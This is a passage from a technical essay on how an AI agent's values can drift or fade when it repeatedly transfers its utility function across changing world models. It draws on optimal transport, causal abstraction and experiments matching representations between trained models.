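A different objection is that a textbook Bayesian agent never has an ontological crisis. It starts with a fixed set of hypotheses, a probability for each, and a utility function defined over the same hypotheses. When something surprises it, it shifts probability towards hypotheses that explain the surprise, or becomes increasingly confused if none does. Its utility function applies throughout, so there is nothing to transfer. de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends a related view of people. On this view, growing awareness means becoming better at telling possibilities apart, which ordinary Bayesianism can accommodate.

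This removes the agent's problem, but its designers still have one. Suppose all the agent's hypotheses concern classical particles. It might explain quantum experiments by supposing that a complicated classical machine produces everything it observes. Its utility function would then count the carbon atoms in the imagined machine, and the agent might find no diamonds in a jeweller's shop. The agent would see nothing wrong, so it would have no reason to ask for help.

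The designers could include a *catch-all* hypothesis, "something else", for whatever they have not foreseen. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all, since the agent cannot specify the possibilities it covers. Even if the agent could make sense of it, the designers would have to choose a utility for "something else" in advance, and without further instructions that one number would apply to carbon-13 diamonds, frozen people and everything else they had not foreseen.

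## How values drift over a series of model changes

An agent that keeps learning will replace its model many times. After the first change, it usually transfers values that have already been transferred before, so a rule that does little harm in one transfer can do a lot of harm over ten. The agent can gradually come to favour worlds that nobody meant it to favour, or the differences between the values it assigns to worlds can shrink until it hardly cares what happens.

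### Joining two couplings

Suppose an agent used one coupling to move from its first model to a second, and another to move from the second to a third, whose worlds are w2. The *gluing lemma* of optimal transport states that a single joint distribution over all three models contains both couplings. For finite models, Peyré gives one explicitly:

P(w0, w1, w2) = P(w0, w1) · P(w1, w2) / Q1(w1).

Summing this over the middle worlds w1 gives a coupling between the first model and the third. Using this coupling in the transfer rule gives the same values as applying the rule twice, because joining two couplings amounts to composing their conditional probabilities (*Lifting couplings in Wasserstein spaces*, 2021). *Joinings in Markov categories* (2026) proves that an agent joining three couplings gets the same result whether it starts with the first two or the last two.

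The formula assumes that the first and last models are independent given the middle one. As *A note on the adapted weak topology in discrete time* (2022) explains, once we know the middle state, learning the first tells us nothing more about the last. Other joint distributions may contain the same two couplings, but an agent that has kept only its transferred values can't use those alternatives, because it has just one number for each w1 and no record of the old worlds that number came from.

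In the running example, the agent's values can change even if it returns to its original model. Suppose it moves from "alive" and "dead" to the three-world model, then goes back to a model with only "alive" and "dead" because its new instruments were unreliable. It uses the same coupling in reverse. At s = 0, "alive" consists of 0.3 active and 0.2 coma, so its value is (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. The value of "dead" is 0.2. The first and last models are identical, but the gap between the values of "alive" and "dead" has shrunk from 1 to 0.6. The gap would be 0.73 at s = 0.2 and 0.43 with the maximum-entropy coupling. The agent could have restored its original values with a record of which comatose people counted as "alive" in the old model, but the gluing formula does not take such a record as input.

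### Small rotations

If the worlds lie on a line, the match that minimizes average squared distance preserves order, so the world at the 30th percentile of one model goes to the 30th percentile of the next. Matching through a middle model therefore gives the same result as matching directly. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, call this property *path independence* and show that distance-minimizing matches in general lack it when the worlds have more than one dimension.

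Peyré explains the failure with normal distributions. The optimal transport map between two of them with the same centre stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes, so it multiplies by a symmetric matrix. Applying two such maps in a row multiplies by the product of their matrices, which is symmetric only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Otherwise the combined map includes some rotation or shear, which the optimal direct map would not. *Multivariate Brenier cumulative distribution functions and their application to non-parametric testing* (2018) also warns that joining such maps can cause "small rotations".

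For example, suppose two measurements describe each world, and the first model gives them a round normal distribution. The second model stretches this distribution by a factor of 2 along the horizontal axis. The third stretches the result by a factor of 3 along one diagonal, and the fourth is the same as the first. The first two steps and their product are

```
first step     second step     both steps
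2  0           2  1            4  1
0  1           1  2            2  2
```

The last step undoes the stretching but not the rotation, which is about 9.5 degrees. Each step used the optimal match, which is unique by Brenier's theorem, yet the agent's values have rotated around the centre. The rotation can't be detected from the probabilities, because rotating a round distribution leaves it unchanged. After 19 such cycles, each world would have roughly the value that the world on the opposite side of the centre originally had.

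### Three worlds on a circle

In a simpler invented example, a model has three equally likely worlds at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle. Each new model rotates them by 40 degrees, and the agent matches each old world with the nearest new one.

| Model | World with value 1 | World with value 0.5 | World with value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 120° | 240° |
| Second | 40° | 160° | 280° |
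| Third | 80° | 200° | 320° |
| Fourth | 120° | 240° | 0° |

Each match is unambiguous, since the nearest new world is always 40 degrees away and the next nearest is 80. After three steps the worlds are back where they began, but each value has moved to the next world, and the world that was best is now the worst. Matching the first model directly with the fourth would have paired worlds at zero distance and left every value in place. The average value and the variance have not changed, so the agent could not detect the drift by checking these two properties, which every coupling guarantees.

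Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on what the angles mean. In a film of a wheel with three identical spokes, turning 40 degrees per frame, the fourth frame looks the same as the first, but each spoke has moved to the next one's place. Following the spokes from frame to frame shows this, while comparing only the first and fourth frames wrongly suggests that no spoke has moved. If the angle is instead a dial reading that means the same thing in every model, the agent has changed its goal for no reason. The probabilities and distances are the same in both cases.

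*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that one-to-one matches between several models give the same result by every route from one model to another exactly when the matches all come from one joint process. Choosing the optimal match for each pair of models separately does not guarantee this.

Chisholm's paradox is a similar puzzle in philosophy. Roderick Chisholm imagined a series of possible worlds in which Adam and Noah exchange their properties one at a time, until each has taken the other's place. Forbes's *Two Solutions to Chisholm's Paradox* quotes Quine's summary that one can change "anything to anything by easy stages". David Lewis held that a person exists in only one world but has similar *counterparts* in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* notes that the counterpart relation rests on similarity and does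 not follow the logic of identity. A counterpart of my counterpart may be too different from me to be my counterpart. Nearest-neighbour matching also relies on similarity, so a series of good matches between successive models can still leave the first and last models poorly matched.

### How blended values fade

Entropy regularisation causes a different problem by blending the values of different worlds at each model change. In an example with two equally likely worlds, valued 1 and 0, matching a world with the wrong partner carries a penalty of 1, matching it with the right one carries none, and the regularisation strength γ is 1. A wrong match then has e⁻¹, or about 0.37, times the probability of a right one, so each new world takes 73% of its value from its proper partner and 27% from the other. The values are 0.73 and 0.27 after one change, 0.61 and 0.39 after two, and 0.55 and 0.45 after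 three. Each change shrinks the gap to 46% of its previous size.

A smaller γ slows this down considerably:

| γ | Gap left after 1 change | After 3 | After 10 | Changes until the gap has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | about 7,600 |
| 0.2 | 0.987 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 1 |

The models in this example can all be identical, so an agent that reran the transfer every night without learning anything would still lose its preferences.

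The reason is that each new world depends on the original only through the worlds in between, which makes the sequence a *Markov chain*. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey what happens to information in such chains. Information about the original world can never increase from one step to the next, and it strictly decreases if the steps are noisy. In the example, it falls from 1 bit to 0.16 bits after one change, 0.03 after two and 0.007 after three.

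How fast preferences can fade depends on the *maximal correlation* ρ, the highest correlation between any numerical feature of the old world and any of the new one. Each transfer keeps at most a fraction ρ² of the variance in utility, and these fractions multiply over several transfers. In the example ρ is 0.46, so each transfer reduces the variance to 0.21 of its previous size.

For finite models, Polyanskiy and Wu report that ρ is below 1 exactly when the links that carry probability form one connected piece. If the links fall into separate pieces, any difference in average value between the pieces lasts indefinitely. Programmers could therefore protect the distinction between life and death by forbidding every link that crosses it. But this requires the probabilities of the new worlds on each side to add up to exactly the old total for that side, and in the running example they do not.

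If model changes keep shrinking the differences between an agent's values, but not the cost of the electricity it pays for, the agent will eventually decide that saving a life isn't worth the power. If the agent cared about nothing else, shrinking all the differences by the same factor wouldn't affect its choices. An agent with values of 0.55 and 0.45 makes the same choices between gambles as one with values of 1 and 0.

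Different values can also fade at different rates. Suppose four equally likely worlds differ in whether a patient is free of pain, which adds 2 to utility, and whether the patient can walk, which adds 1. Let a mismatch cost 1 for pain and 3 for walking, with γ still at 1. Each change multiplies the value of being free of pain by 0.46 and the value of walking by 0.91. After two changes, being free of pain adds 0.43 and walking adds 0.82. The agent would now choose to restore a patient's ability to walk over relieving their pain, because the cost function has a lower penalty for mismatches in pain.

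One benefit of fading is that it also shrinks the effects of old mistakes. Polyanskiy and Wu describe how Boyen and Koller used this to track the hidden state of a changing system with approximate calculations. Each approximation adds an error, but earlier errors keep shrinking, so the total error stays bounded. The method works because new observations keep replacing the information that fades. An agent, however, gets no new information about its values unless it goes back to the people who gave it the goal.

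### Causal matches over many steps

A transformation between models is exact if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that a chain of exact transformations is also exact. After such a chain, the agent still evaluates every action on the list as it did at the start, however many models lie in between.

Real matches are rarely exact, so it matters how their errors add up. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of error, can be misleading when simplifications are combined. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. A simplified model ignores one of them, and a further simplification ignores both. When both machines are at their highest setting, the divergence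 is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest reading, and the final model gives 0.01%. They also show that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small.

Abstraction error can be measured as the largest *Jensen–Shannon distance* over all interventions. This distance never exceeds 1, and the error of a chain is at most the sum of the errors of its steps. In the air-conditioner example, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole chain has an error of 0.37, which is below their sum of 0.42.

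An agent can turn this into a limit on how wrong its evaluations can be. By Pinsker's inequality, a total error of 0.1 can change the expected value of an action by at most about 0.12 times the gap between the best and worst utility. But after 100 steps with an error of 0.01 each, the bound on the total is 1, which rules nothing out.

The circle example shows how causal testing can expose drift. Suppose the agent can put the system into any of the three worlds and press a button. The first and fourth models both predict that a lamp will then light with probability 0.9 at 0 degrees, 0.5 at 120 and 0.1 at 240. The chain of nearest matches pairs the fourth model's world at 0 degrees with the first model's world at 240. If that pairing were correct, the fourth model would predict a probability of 0.1 at 0 degrees, but it predicts 0.9.

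So at least one step in the chain must have broken the causal match. The two predictions are 0.73 apart, so at least one step has an error of 0.24 or more. If the fourth model had predicted 0.9 at 120 degrees, 0.5 at 240 and 0.1 at 0, the responses would have rotated with the worlds, and the agent would have had good reason to accept the new values.

Gradual drift is easier to detect if the agent compares its latest model with the original instead of the previous one. If the worlds reached the same position in 120 steps of one degree, the lamp's predicted probability might change by less than 0.01 at each step. An agent that tested every model against the one before it would need tens of thousands of presses to notice the change, but it would need only a handful if it compared the latest predictions with the original ones.

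Rischel and Weichwald also describe a game for measuring a model's error against reality. A coin flip decides whether an intervention's result comes from carrying it out or from the model. A player sees the intervention and the result, then states the probability that the result was real. The better a player can do, the larger the model's error. The measurement doesn't depend on how many earlier models there were, so the agent doesn't have to rely on a sum of old errors.

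### Why Armstrong's distance misses the drift

Armstrong's distance L(r) might seem a natural way to monitor a long series of changes, since Armstrong proposed it as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is. It is the smallest amount by which one would have to change the two models' probabilities before a coupling along the relation r could exist:

L(r) = the minimum of Σ |Q0 − Q0′| + Σ |Q1 − Q1′|,

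where Q0′ and Q1′ are any probabilities that do allow a coupling on r. In the running example L(r) is zero. If coma and frozen had a combined probability of 0.4, they would be 0.1 short of the 0.5 that "dead" needs. Moving 0.1 to them from active would change two groups of worlds by 0.1 each, so L(r) would be 0.2.

Armstrong proved that this distance obeys a triangle inequality. If r links the first model to the second and p links the second to the third, then

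L(r followed by p) ≤ L(r) + L(p).

The inequality needs only the weak condition on links that Armstrong also uses for models that do not quite agree. The proof first shows that adjusting only one of the two models is always enough to reach the minimum. We can therefore adjust the first and third models to fit the second, leaving the second unchanged. The two resulting couplings share the second model, so the gluing lemma joins them. The total adjustment is L(r) + L(p), and the smallest direct adjustment between the first and third models cannot be larger.

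So by this measure, a series of small crises is never larger than the sum of its steps. But in the circle example, every step links each world to one other world with the same probability, 1/3. No adjustment is needed, so L(r) is zero at each step and for the whole chain, even though the best and worst worlds have changed places. The distance takes the links as given and measures only how well the probabilities match along them, so links to the wrong worlds don't increase it if those worlds are equally likely. L(r) is also zero throughout the fading example.

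Armstrong acknowledges that L(r) does not depend on how the features themselves change. He suggests measuring that change with mutual information, which would detect fading, since it falls from 1 bit to 0.007 bits in the two-world example. It would not detect the rotation in the circle example, because each world always determines its original partner exactly and the mutual information therefore stays at its maximum of 1.58 bits.

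### Going back to the original model

An agent could keep its original model and utility function and transfer from them every time, instead of from its latest values. Errors would then not accumulate from one transfer to the next. In the circle example, nothing would have moved by the fourth model. In the fading example, the gap would still fall to 0.46 at the first transfer but would stay there however many models followed.

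A result by De Lara and Ganassali supports this remedy. They prove that one-to-one maps between several distributions are path independent if they all pass through one fixed reference. The original model can serve as this reference. They also describe another path-independent method, which matches one measurement first, then the second given the first, and so on, but it depends on the order of the measurements, which someone has to choose. Path independence ensures only that the matches are consistent with each other, so the match between the original model and the latest one could still be wrong.

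A direct match also has to span a larger change, and nearest neighbours are less reliable over long distances. If the worlds on the circle move like the spokes of a wheel, the world at 0 degrees has moved to 80 degrees by the third model. But the world in that model nearest to 0 degrees is at 320 degrees, 40 degrees away in the other direction. The direct match would wrongly pick that one, for the same reason that wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards, whereas following each step would have given the right answer.

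Intermediate scientific theories may be needed to connect old concepts with new ones. For example, it would be hard to justify matching an everyday idea of warmth directly with a quantum state without the theory of moving particles, which explains why the two are connected. Causal evidence may not replace that explanation. Felekis and colleagues note that perfect causal abstractions are rare, partly because a coarser model leaves out detail. Also, the older the original model, the more of its predictions about actions are likely to be wrong.

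Direct matching can also make values jump. Suppose the worlds on the circle turn gradually. The direct match keeps the same pairs of worlds until they have turned 60 degrees, then pairs each old world with its neighbour on the other side. After a turn of 59 degrees, the best world is the one at 59 degrees, but after a turn of 61 degrees, it is the one at 301 degrees. A one-to-one match that never jumps must keep the same pairs throughout, so it ends up with the rotated values. The agent must therefore accept a jump or a rotation, unless it blends values near the switch.

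Going back to the original model also discards whatever people have told the agent since. Suppose they said, after the first change, that being in a coma is better than being frozen. The original model can't express this, so the agent would have to store it separately and transfer it from the later model. It may be simpler to treat each model in which people have checked the agent's values as a new starting point. Drift could then accumulate only between checks. With γ at 0.2, for example, a check after every ten changes would keep the gap in the two-world example from falling below 0.87.

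The remedy is probably most useful if the agent calculates the values both step by step and directly, then compares the results. In the circle example, the two methods already disagree at the third model, where the step-by-step match puts the highest value at 80 degrees and the direct match puts it at 320. When the results disagree, the agent could press the button or ask someone before acting. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both calculations usually rely on the same cost function and would share its mistakes.

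## Whether similar models lead to similar decisions

A close match shows that the new worlds resemble the old ones. Programmers also need to know whether an agent that plans with the new model will do about as well by its old goals. The easiest case to study is when both models describe worlds by the same measurements and the goal refers only to those measurements, so it needs no translation. Even then, two models can be almost identical by the usual measure and imply completely different prospects for the agent.

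### One-off choices

The *Wasserstein distance* between two models is the lowest average distance between paired worlds that any coupling can achieve. It is the minimum in Kantorovich's problem when the cost of a pair is the distance between its two worlds.

Suppose a payoff changes by at most L for each unit of distance between worlds. Its expected values in the two models then differ by at most

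L × Wasserstein distance.

For any coupling, the difference between the two expected payoffs is the average difference within the pairs, and the payoffs within each pair differ by at most L times the distance between its members. The expected payoffs therefore differ by at most L times the average distance, even for the coupling that makes this average smallest. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) uses this bound, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality, in a theory of control under uncertain noise.

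In the running example, the distance between the two models is 0.2 when measured with the brain-activity scores. An agent whose only goal was brain activity would expect 0.5 in the old model and 0.46 in the new one. The difference of 0.04 is well within the bound.

The inequality also limits the loss from a one-off choice, as long as the choice doesn't alter the probabilities. If an agent chooses with one model and the other is correct, it can overrate the action it picks by up to L times the distance and underrate the best action by up to the same amount. It therefore loses at most 2L times the distance, which is 0.02 when the distance is 0.01 and L is 1.

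However, L depends on how we measure distance, so the choice of distance determines which goals the guarantee covers. If we measure by brain activity, "frozen" and "dead" both score 0, so the distance between them is zero. A goal that ranks frozen people above dead ones then has no finite L, and the inequality guarantees nothing for it.

### A signal that reveals a coin

The guarantee can fail when the agent observes something before it acts. Blanchet, Larsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics*, use a standard example in which a signal comes first and a coin then lands +1 or −1:

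| Model | Half the time | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | signal 0, coin +1 | signal 0, coin −1 |
| Revealing | signal +0.01, coin +1 | signal −0.01, coin −1 |

If we pair the worlds in which the coin lands the same way, the two worlds in each pair are 0.01 apart. No coupling gives a smaller distance, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

Suppose an agent sees the signal and then calls the coin, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Every strategy has an expected payoff of 0 in the blank model, but in the revealing model the agent can always earn 1 by calling +1 after a positive signal and −1 after a negative one. The signal could be a faint chemical marker that shows which frozen people doctors can revive. A model that includes the marker would be close in Wasserstein distance to one that omits it, but only the model with the marker would let the agent choose the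 right patients.

The inequality gives no useful limit here because the agent's strategy can respond sharply to the signal. For example, the agent could stake 100 times the signal on +1, with a negative stake counting as a bet on −1. This strategy also earns 1 in the revealing model and 0 in the blank one. Its payoff changes by 100 for each unit of signal, so the inequality allows a difference of 100 × 0.01 = 1, which equals the actual difference. Forbidding sharp responses would restore the guarantee, but the agent would then have to ignore reliable evidence whenever it was faint.

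### Matches that may not look ahead

The optimal coupling in this example pairs the blank signal with a signal that depends on how the blank model's coin later lands. Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019), in *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance*, remark that such use of the future "almost seems like cheating". An agent that has seen only the signal can't use the coin this way.

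A *bicausal coupling* rules this out in both directions. Once we know one model's history up to some moment, learning its future must give us no further information about the other model's history up to that moment. "Causal" here refers only to the order of events, not to what causes what. The *adapted Wasserstein distance* is the lowest average distance that a bicausal coupling can achieve.

In the coin example, the blank signal must pair with +0.01 half the time and −0.01 half the time, however the blank model's coin is going to land. The two coins are then independent. They disagree half the time, and when they disagree they are 2 apart. The adapted distance is therefore

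0.01 + ½ × 2 = 1.01.

When this distance between two models is small, the best expected payoff from decisions that depend on observations is similar in both. Wang (2026), in *Limit distributions and bootstrap for smooth adapted Wasserstein distances*, gives a short proof for *optimal stopping* problems, in which an agent watches a process and decides when to stop and collect a payoff. If payoffs change by at most L per unit of distance, the best expected payoffs in the two models differ by at most L times the adapted distance.

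The proof starts with any stopping rule for the first model and any bicausal coupling. An agent in the second model can use the coupling to simulate a history of the first model, one step at a time, and stop when the rule would stop the simulated history. The simulation uses only observations the agent has already made. The agent's payoff falls short of the original by at most L times the average distance between the paired histories. Exchanging the models gives the bound in the other direction. The same reasoning applies to calling the coin, where the bound is 1.01 and the actual difference is 1.

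Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues prove a similar result for traders who maximise expected utility with a limit on the size of their positions. *All Adapted Topologies are Equal* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) compares several notions of similarity that researchers in probability, economics and operations research had proposed independently. When the number of time steps is fixed, a sequence of models that converges to a given model under one of these notions converges to it under all of them. This shared notion of convergence is the weakest one that makes the best achievable payoff converge in every stopping problem with continuous, bounded payoffs. Any weaker notion would therefore count some models as similar even though they differ in what an agent can achieve.

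An old plan can still fail when the adapted distance is small. Suppose that in a third model, a signal of +0.01 comes before −1 and a signal of −0.01 comes before +1. Each signal in the revealing model can be paired with the opposite signal in the third model without looking ahead, so the two models are only 0.02 apart. The agent can earn 1 in either model, but if it keeps its old rule for calling the coin in the third, it will be wrong every time and earn −1.

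Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues bound the extra error in covering a financial risk when a trader's model changes. If the trader adopts a new strategy for the new model, the extra error is at most a constant times the adapted distance. If the trader keeps the old strategy, the bound has another term, which grows with how sharply the strategy responds to prices. An agent that changes its world model should therefore plan again, or translate its old plan through the coupling, even when the adapted distance is tiny.

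### When the ordinary distance is enough

The coin example is extreme, because a change of 0.02 in the signal reverses the outcome. Blanchet and colleagues prove that if the next event depends smoothly on what has happened so far, the adapted distance is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary distance. This guarantee is still weaker than the one for fixed payoffs, because making the bound ten times smaller requires an ordinary distance a hundred times smaller.

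They also show that adding a fixed amount of random noise to both models removes the difference between the two notions of convergence. In the coin example, normally distributed noise on the signal makes the revealing model much less useful to the agent:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.008 |

An agent with crude instruments may therefore be safe using the ordinary distance. But people often revise a model because better instruments become available, and those instruments would also let the agent exploit small differences that noise used to hide.

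The failure also depends on treating a signal of 0.01 as nearly the same as a signal of 0. *Total variation* instead treats all different worlds as equally far apart, however similar they are. The blank and revealing models have no world in common, so the total variation distance between them is as large as possible. Beiglböck and Zona (2025) report in *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* that forbidding couplings to look ahead raises total variation by a factor of at most 2n − 1 over n steps. They also bound the adapted version in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For instance, if the divergence is 0.0002 over ten steps, some bicausal coupling pairs identical histories at least 96.8% of the time.

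That is reassuring when a new model keeps the old worlds and only adjusts their probabilities, but it doesn't help an agent in an ontological crisis, whose new model may contain none of the old worlds.

### Wine, wealth and health

Similar models can also predict different effects for the same action. The *average treatment effect* is the difference in the average outcome between treating everyone and treating nobody. Cheridito and Eckstein (2023), in *Optimal Transport and Wasserstein Distances for Causal Models*, show that this effect can differ greatly between models that are very close in Wasserstein distance.

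In their example, half of a population is wealthy. Among the wealthy, 90% drink wine and 90% are healthy. Among everyone else, both figures are 10%. Within each group, wine and health are unrelated, so the treatment effect of wine is 0. One model records wealth as 0.01 for the wealthy and 0 for the others. A second model has the same figures for wine and health but records everyone's wealth as 0. In the second model, 82% of wine drinkers are healthy, compared with 18% of the rest, and nothing else in the model could explain the gap, so the treatment effect is 0.64.

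The Wasserstein distance between these models is 0.005, because half the population moves by 0.01. An agent with the second model would hand out wine and expect a large improvement in health that would not occur.

Cheridito and Eckstein solve the problem by requiring couplings to respect a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable in one model may depend only on its direct causes, its counterpart in the other model, the counterpart's direct causes and independent noise. A coupling that meets this condition in both directions is *G-bicausal*, where G is the graph. The resulting distance is the ordinary one if every variable may affect every other, and the adapted one if every variable may affect all later ones. Removing arrows adds constraints, so it can only increase the distance. For the two wine models, the distance rises from 0.005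 to 0.805.

Cheridito and Eckstein prove that the treatment effects in two models differ by at most a constant times this new distance. The result assumes that the outcome is bounded and that treatment and non-treatment each have a probability of at least δ, whatever values the direct causes of treatment take. The constant in their proof grows at least as fast as 1/δ². If some group of patients receives a treatment only 1% of the time, the constant is at least 10,000, so the guarantee is of little use for rarely tried treatments.

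They also show that small changes to a model's equations and noise produce small distances, even under the stricter distance, provided that the equations respond smoothly to their inputs.

*Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) extends the result from treatment effects to decisions. It considers problems in which a decision about a target variable may use only the target's direct causes. Under mild conditions on the payoff, the best achievable performance changes continuously with the graph-based distance, but it can jump between models that are arbitrarily close under the ordinary distance. For example, if the task is to predict the coin from the signal, the smallest mean squared error is 0 in the revealing model and 1 in the blank one.

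Visentin and Cheridito also prove that the best decision rule has the best worst-case result across a wide range of interventions. These interventions must not change how the target depends on its direct causes, or give those causes values that never occurred before. The thawing example needed a similar assumption, which failed when the clinic chose whom to thaw by a feature the model left out.

### Combining low cost with causal constraints

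These results show that an agent can both minimise cost and respect cause and effect, by looking for the lowest-cost coupling among those that respect the order of events or a causal graph. COTA also combines the two, but it penalises causal mismatches instead of forbidding them.

Using a bicausal coupling to transfer values can go badly wrong, however. Suppose that the revealing model is the old one, the blank model is the new one, and the agent assigns utility 1 to the coin landing +1 and utility 0 to −1. The ordinary cheapest coupling transfers these values unchanged. The only bicausal coupling treats the two models as independent, so both outcomes receive utility 0.5 and the agent no longer cares how the coin lands. If we forbid pairs in which the coins differ, no bicausal coupling exists. The agent has less information about the coin under the new model, but that is no reason to change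 what it wants.

It therefore seems better to use the constrained distance as a test first. If this distance is small, the constrained coupling can carry the values without much distortion, as long as utility changes slowly between nearby worlds. If it is much larger than the ordinary distance, the models may disagree about what the agent can learn or bring about, and people should find out why before the agent acts.

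The test requires a correct graph. Visentin and Cheridito stress that their method takes as input a graph that someone has to estimate beforehand. With a wrong graph, the test can be falsely reassuring. If the researchers had left wealth out of the wine example, the two models would have had the same probabilities for wine and health. The distance between them would have been zero, and both would have given the wrong effect of 0.64.

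The adapted distance and Armstrong's both obey the triangle inequality, but Cheridito and Eckstein show that their graph-based distance does not always do so. When a model changes repeatedly, adding up the graph-based distances between successive versions may therefore understate the total change.

The calculations also take more computing. The standard method works backwards from the last step, solving a transport problem for every pair of histories and using the results as costs one step earlier. With ten possible outcomes at each of five steps, the last step alone involves 100 million pairs of histories. *Fitted value iteration methods for bicausal optimal transport* (2023) replaces these tables of costs with learned functions, and *Nested Optimal Transport Distances* (2025) runs the calculations in parallel. *Computational methods for adapted optimal transport* (2022) finds that a version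 of Sinkhorn's algorithm beats exact backward calculation when each step has 50 or more outcomes, but not when it has 10 or 25.

Wang explains another problem, caused by learning the models from data. Suppose a hospital records temperatures so precisely that no two patients have the same first reading. In a model that lists the recorded histories, the first reading identifies the patient and so determines everything that happens afterwards. An agent using this model would plan as if it knew the future, and collecting more records of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

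Blurring the observations with noise solves this, but it changes the decision problem. In Wang's test on a simulated financial option, blurring raised the option's value from 7.94 to 8.97. With 12,800 samples, the typical error bound on the blurred value was 0.52, although 95% of the actual errors were below about 0.13. An agent that used such bounds to judge whether two models were similar enough would reject many harmless changes.

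## Whether structure alone finds the right match between trained models

The guarantees in the previous section apply only once someone has matched the two models' measurements. If two good models of the same world share enough structure, an agent could find the match itself by comparing distances within each model, as Gromov–Wasserstein matching does. Researchers can test this on trained neural networks by hiding a known match from a method and checking whether the method recovers it.

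A matching program always returns a match, so its output alone is no evidence that the match is correct. Even a correct match between two models' representations doesn't guarantee that anything related to values still works after the transfer, and few experiments test both the match and the transfer.

### Colours and objects

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) asked people with typical colour vision to compare pairs drawn from 93 colours and rate how different the two looked. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the colours' numerical codes. The researchers then ran Gromov–Wasserstein matching 500 times, without specifying which colours corresponded, and kept the match with the least distortion. For comparison, they also matched the typical ratings with those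 of people with red-green colour blindness and with two standard systems for measuring colour, LAB and RGB.

| Compared with typical human ratings | Correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Guessing would match about one colour correctly. LAB correlates with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, yet nearly all its matches are wrong. Computing the correlation requires the correct pairs, so a high value doesn't mean that anyone could have found them. Matching by structure failed even between two groups of people looking at the same colours.

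GPT-4's success may partly reflect a background it shares with the participants. Kawakita and colleagues point out that the model probably learned mostly from English text and that the participants came from an English-speaking region. They compared ratings that GPT-4 wrote, not its internal representations, and didn't test anything related to values.

Exact matches are rarer for everyday objects. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, matched image models with 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects. CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, did best, with about 20% of objects matched exactly. Models trained only on unlabelled images did no better than chance at matching exact objects, but they beat chance at finding the right category. Such a match might pair an animal with the wrong animal rather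 than with a vehicle.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried to match 33 vision models with 27 language models. Many of the matches were better than chance, but accuracy depended heavily on which categories they included, so they developed a way to pick sets of categories that were likely to work. An agent can't choose categories this way, because its goal determines which ones matter. Agreement between the two kinds of model also fell steadily as the researchers scrambled the correct pairs, even with untrained networks, so some of the shared structure doesn't come from learning about the world.

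### Translating text without paired examples

An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between two such models without seeing any text embedded by both. It trains on a million texts embedded by each model. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network can't distinguish. Training also rewards the translator for recovering the original embedding after translating it there and back, and for preserving the similarities between texts.

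A translation counts as correct if its nearest neighbour is the embedding that the target model gives to the same text. For embedding models built on different underlying networks, the results were:

| Test texts | Candidates | Correct translations, range over model pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia answers and user questions | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

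On the first kind of text, Gromov–Wasserstein matching got about 0% right for these pairs, even though its task was easier because it received the target model's embeddings of the same texts. Shared structure was enough to find the match, but this standard structural method failed to find it. For one pair, the embeddings from vec2vec and Gromov–Wasserstein matching had the same average similarity to the correct ones (0.83), but vec2vec was right 84% of the time and Gromov–Wasserstein matching almost never. An agent that checked only average similarity would have accepted either method's match.

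Vec2vec is also fragile. Removing any of its main components reduced accuracy to about 0% in the pair of models that Jha and colleagues tested. Accuracy fell from 92% to 1% when they used 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million. They also trained from several random starting points and kept the best result. An agent could do the same only if it could recognise the best result without knowing the correct matches.

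The method probably succeeded largely because its two million training texts, though they did not overlap, came from the same collection. Accuracy dropped on medical records, which were much less like that collection. To test whether meaning survived translation, Jha and colleagues also used the translated records to identify patients' diseases. When the two models were built on different networks, the ten best guesses included a correct disease for 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% using the target model's own embeddings. This tests meaning rather than values, but a hospital's agent would need to preserve at least this kind of meaning to carry over a goal about its patients.

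### The convergence hypothesis since 2024

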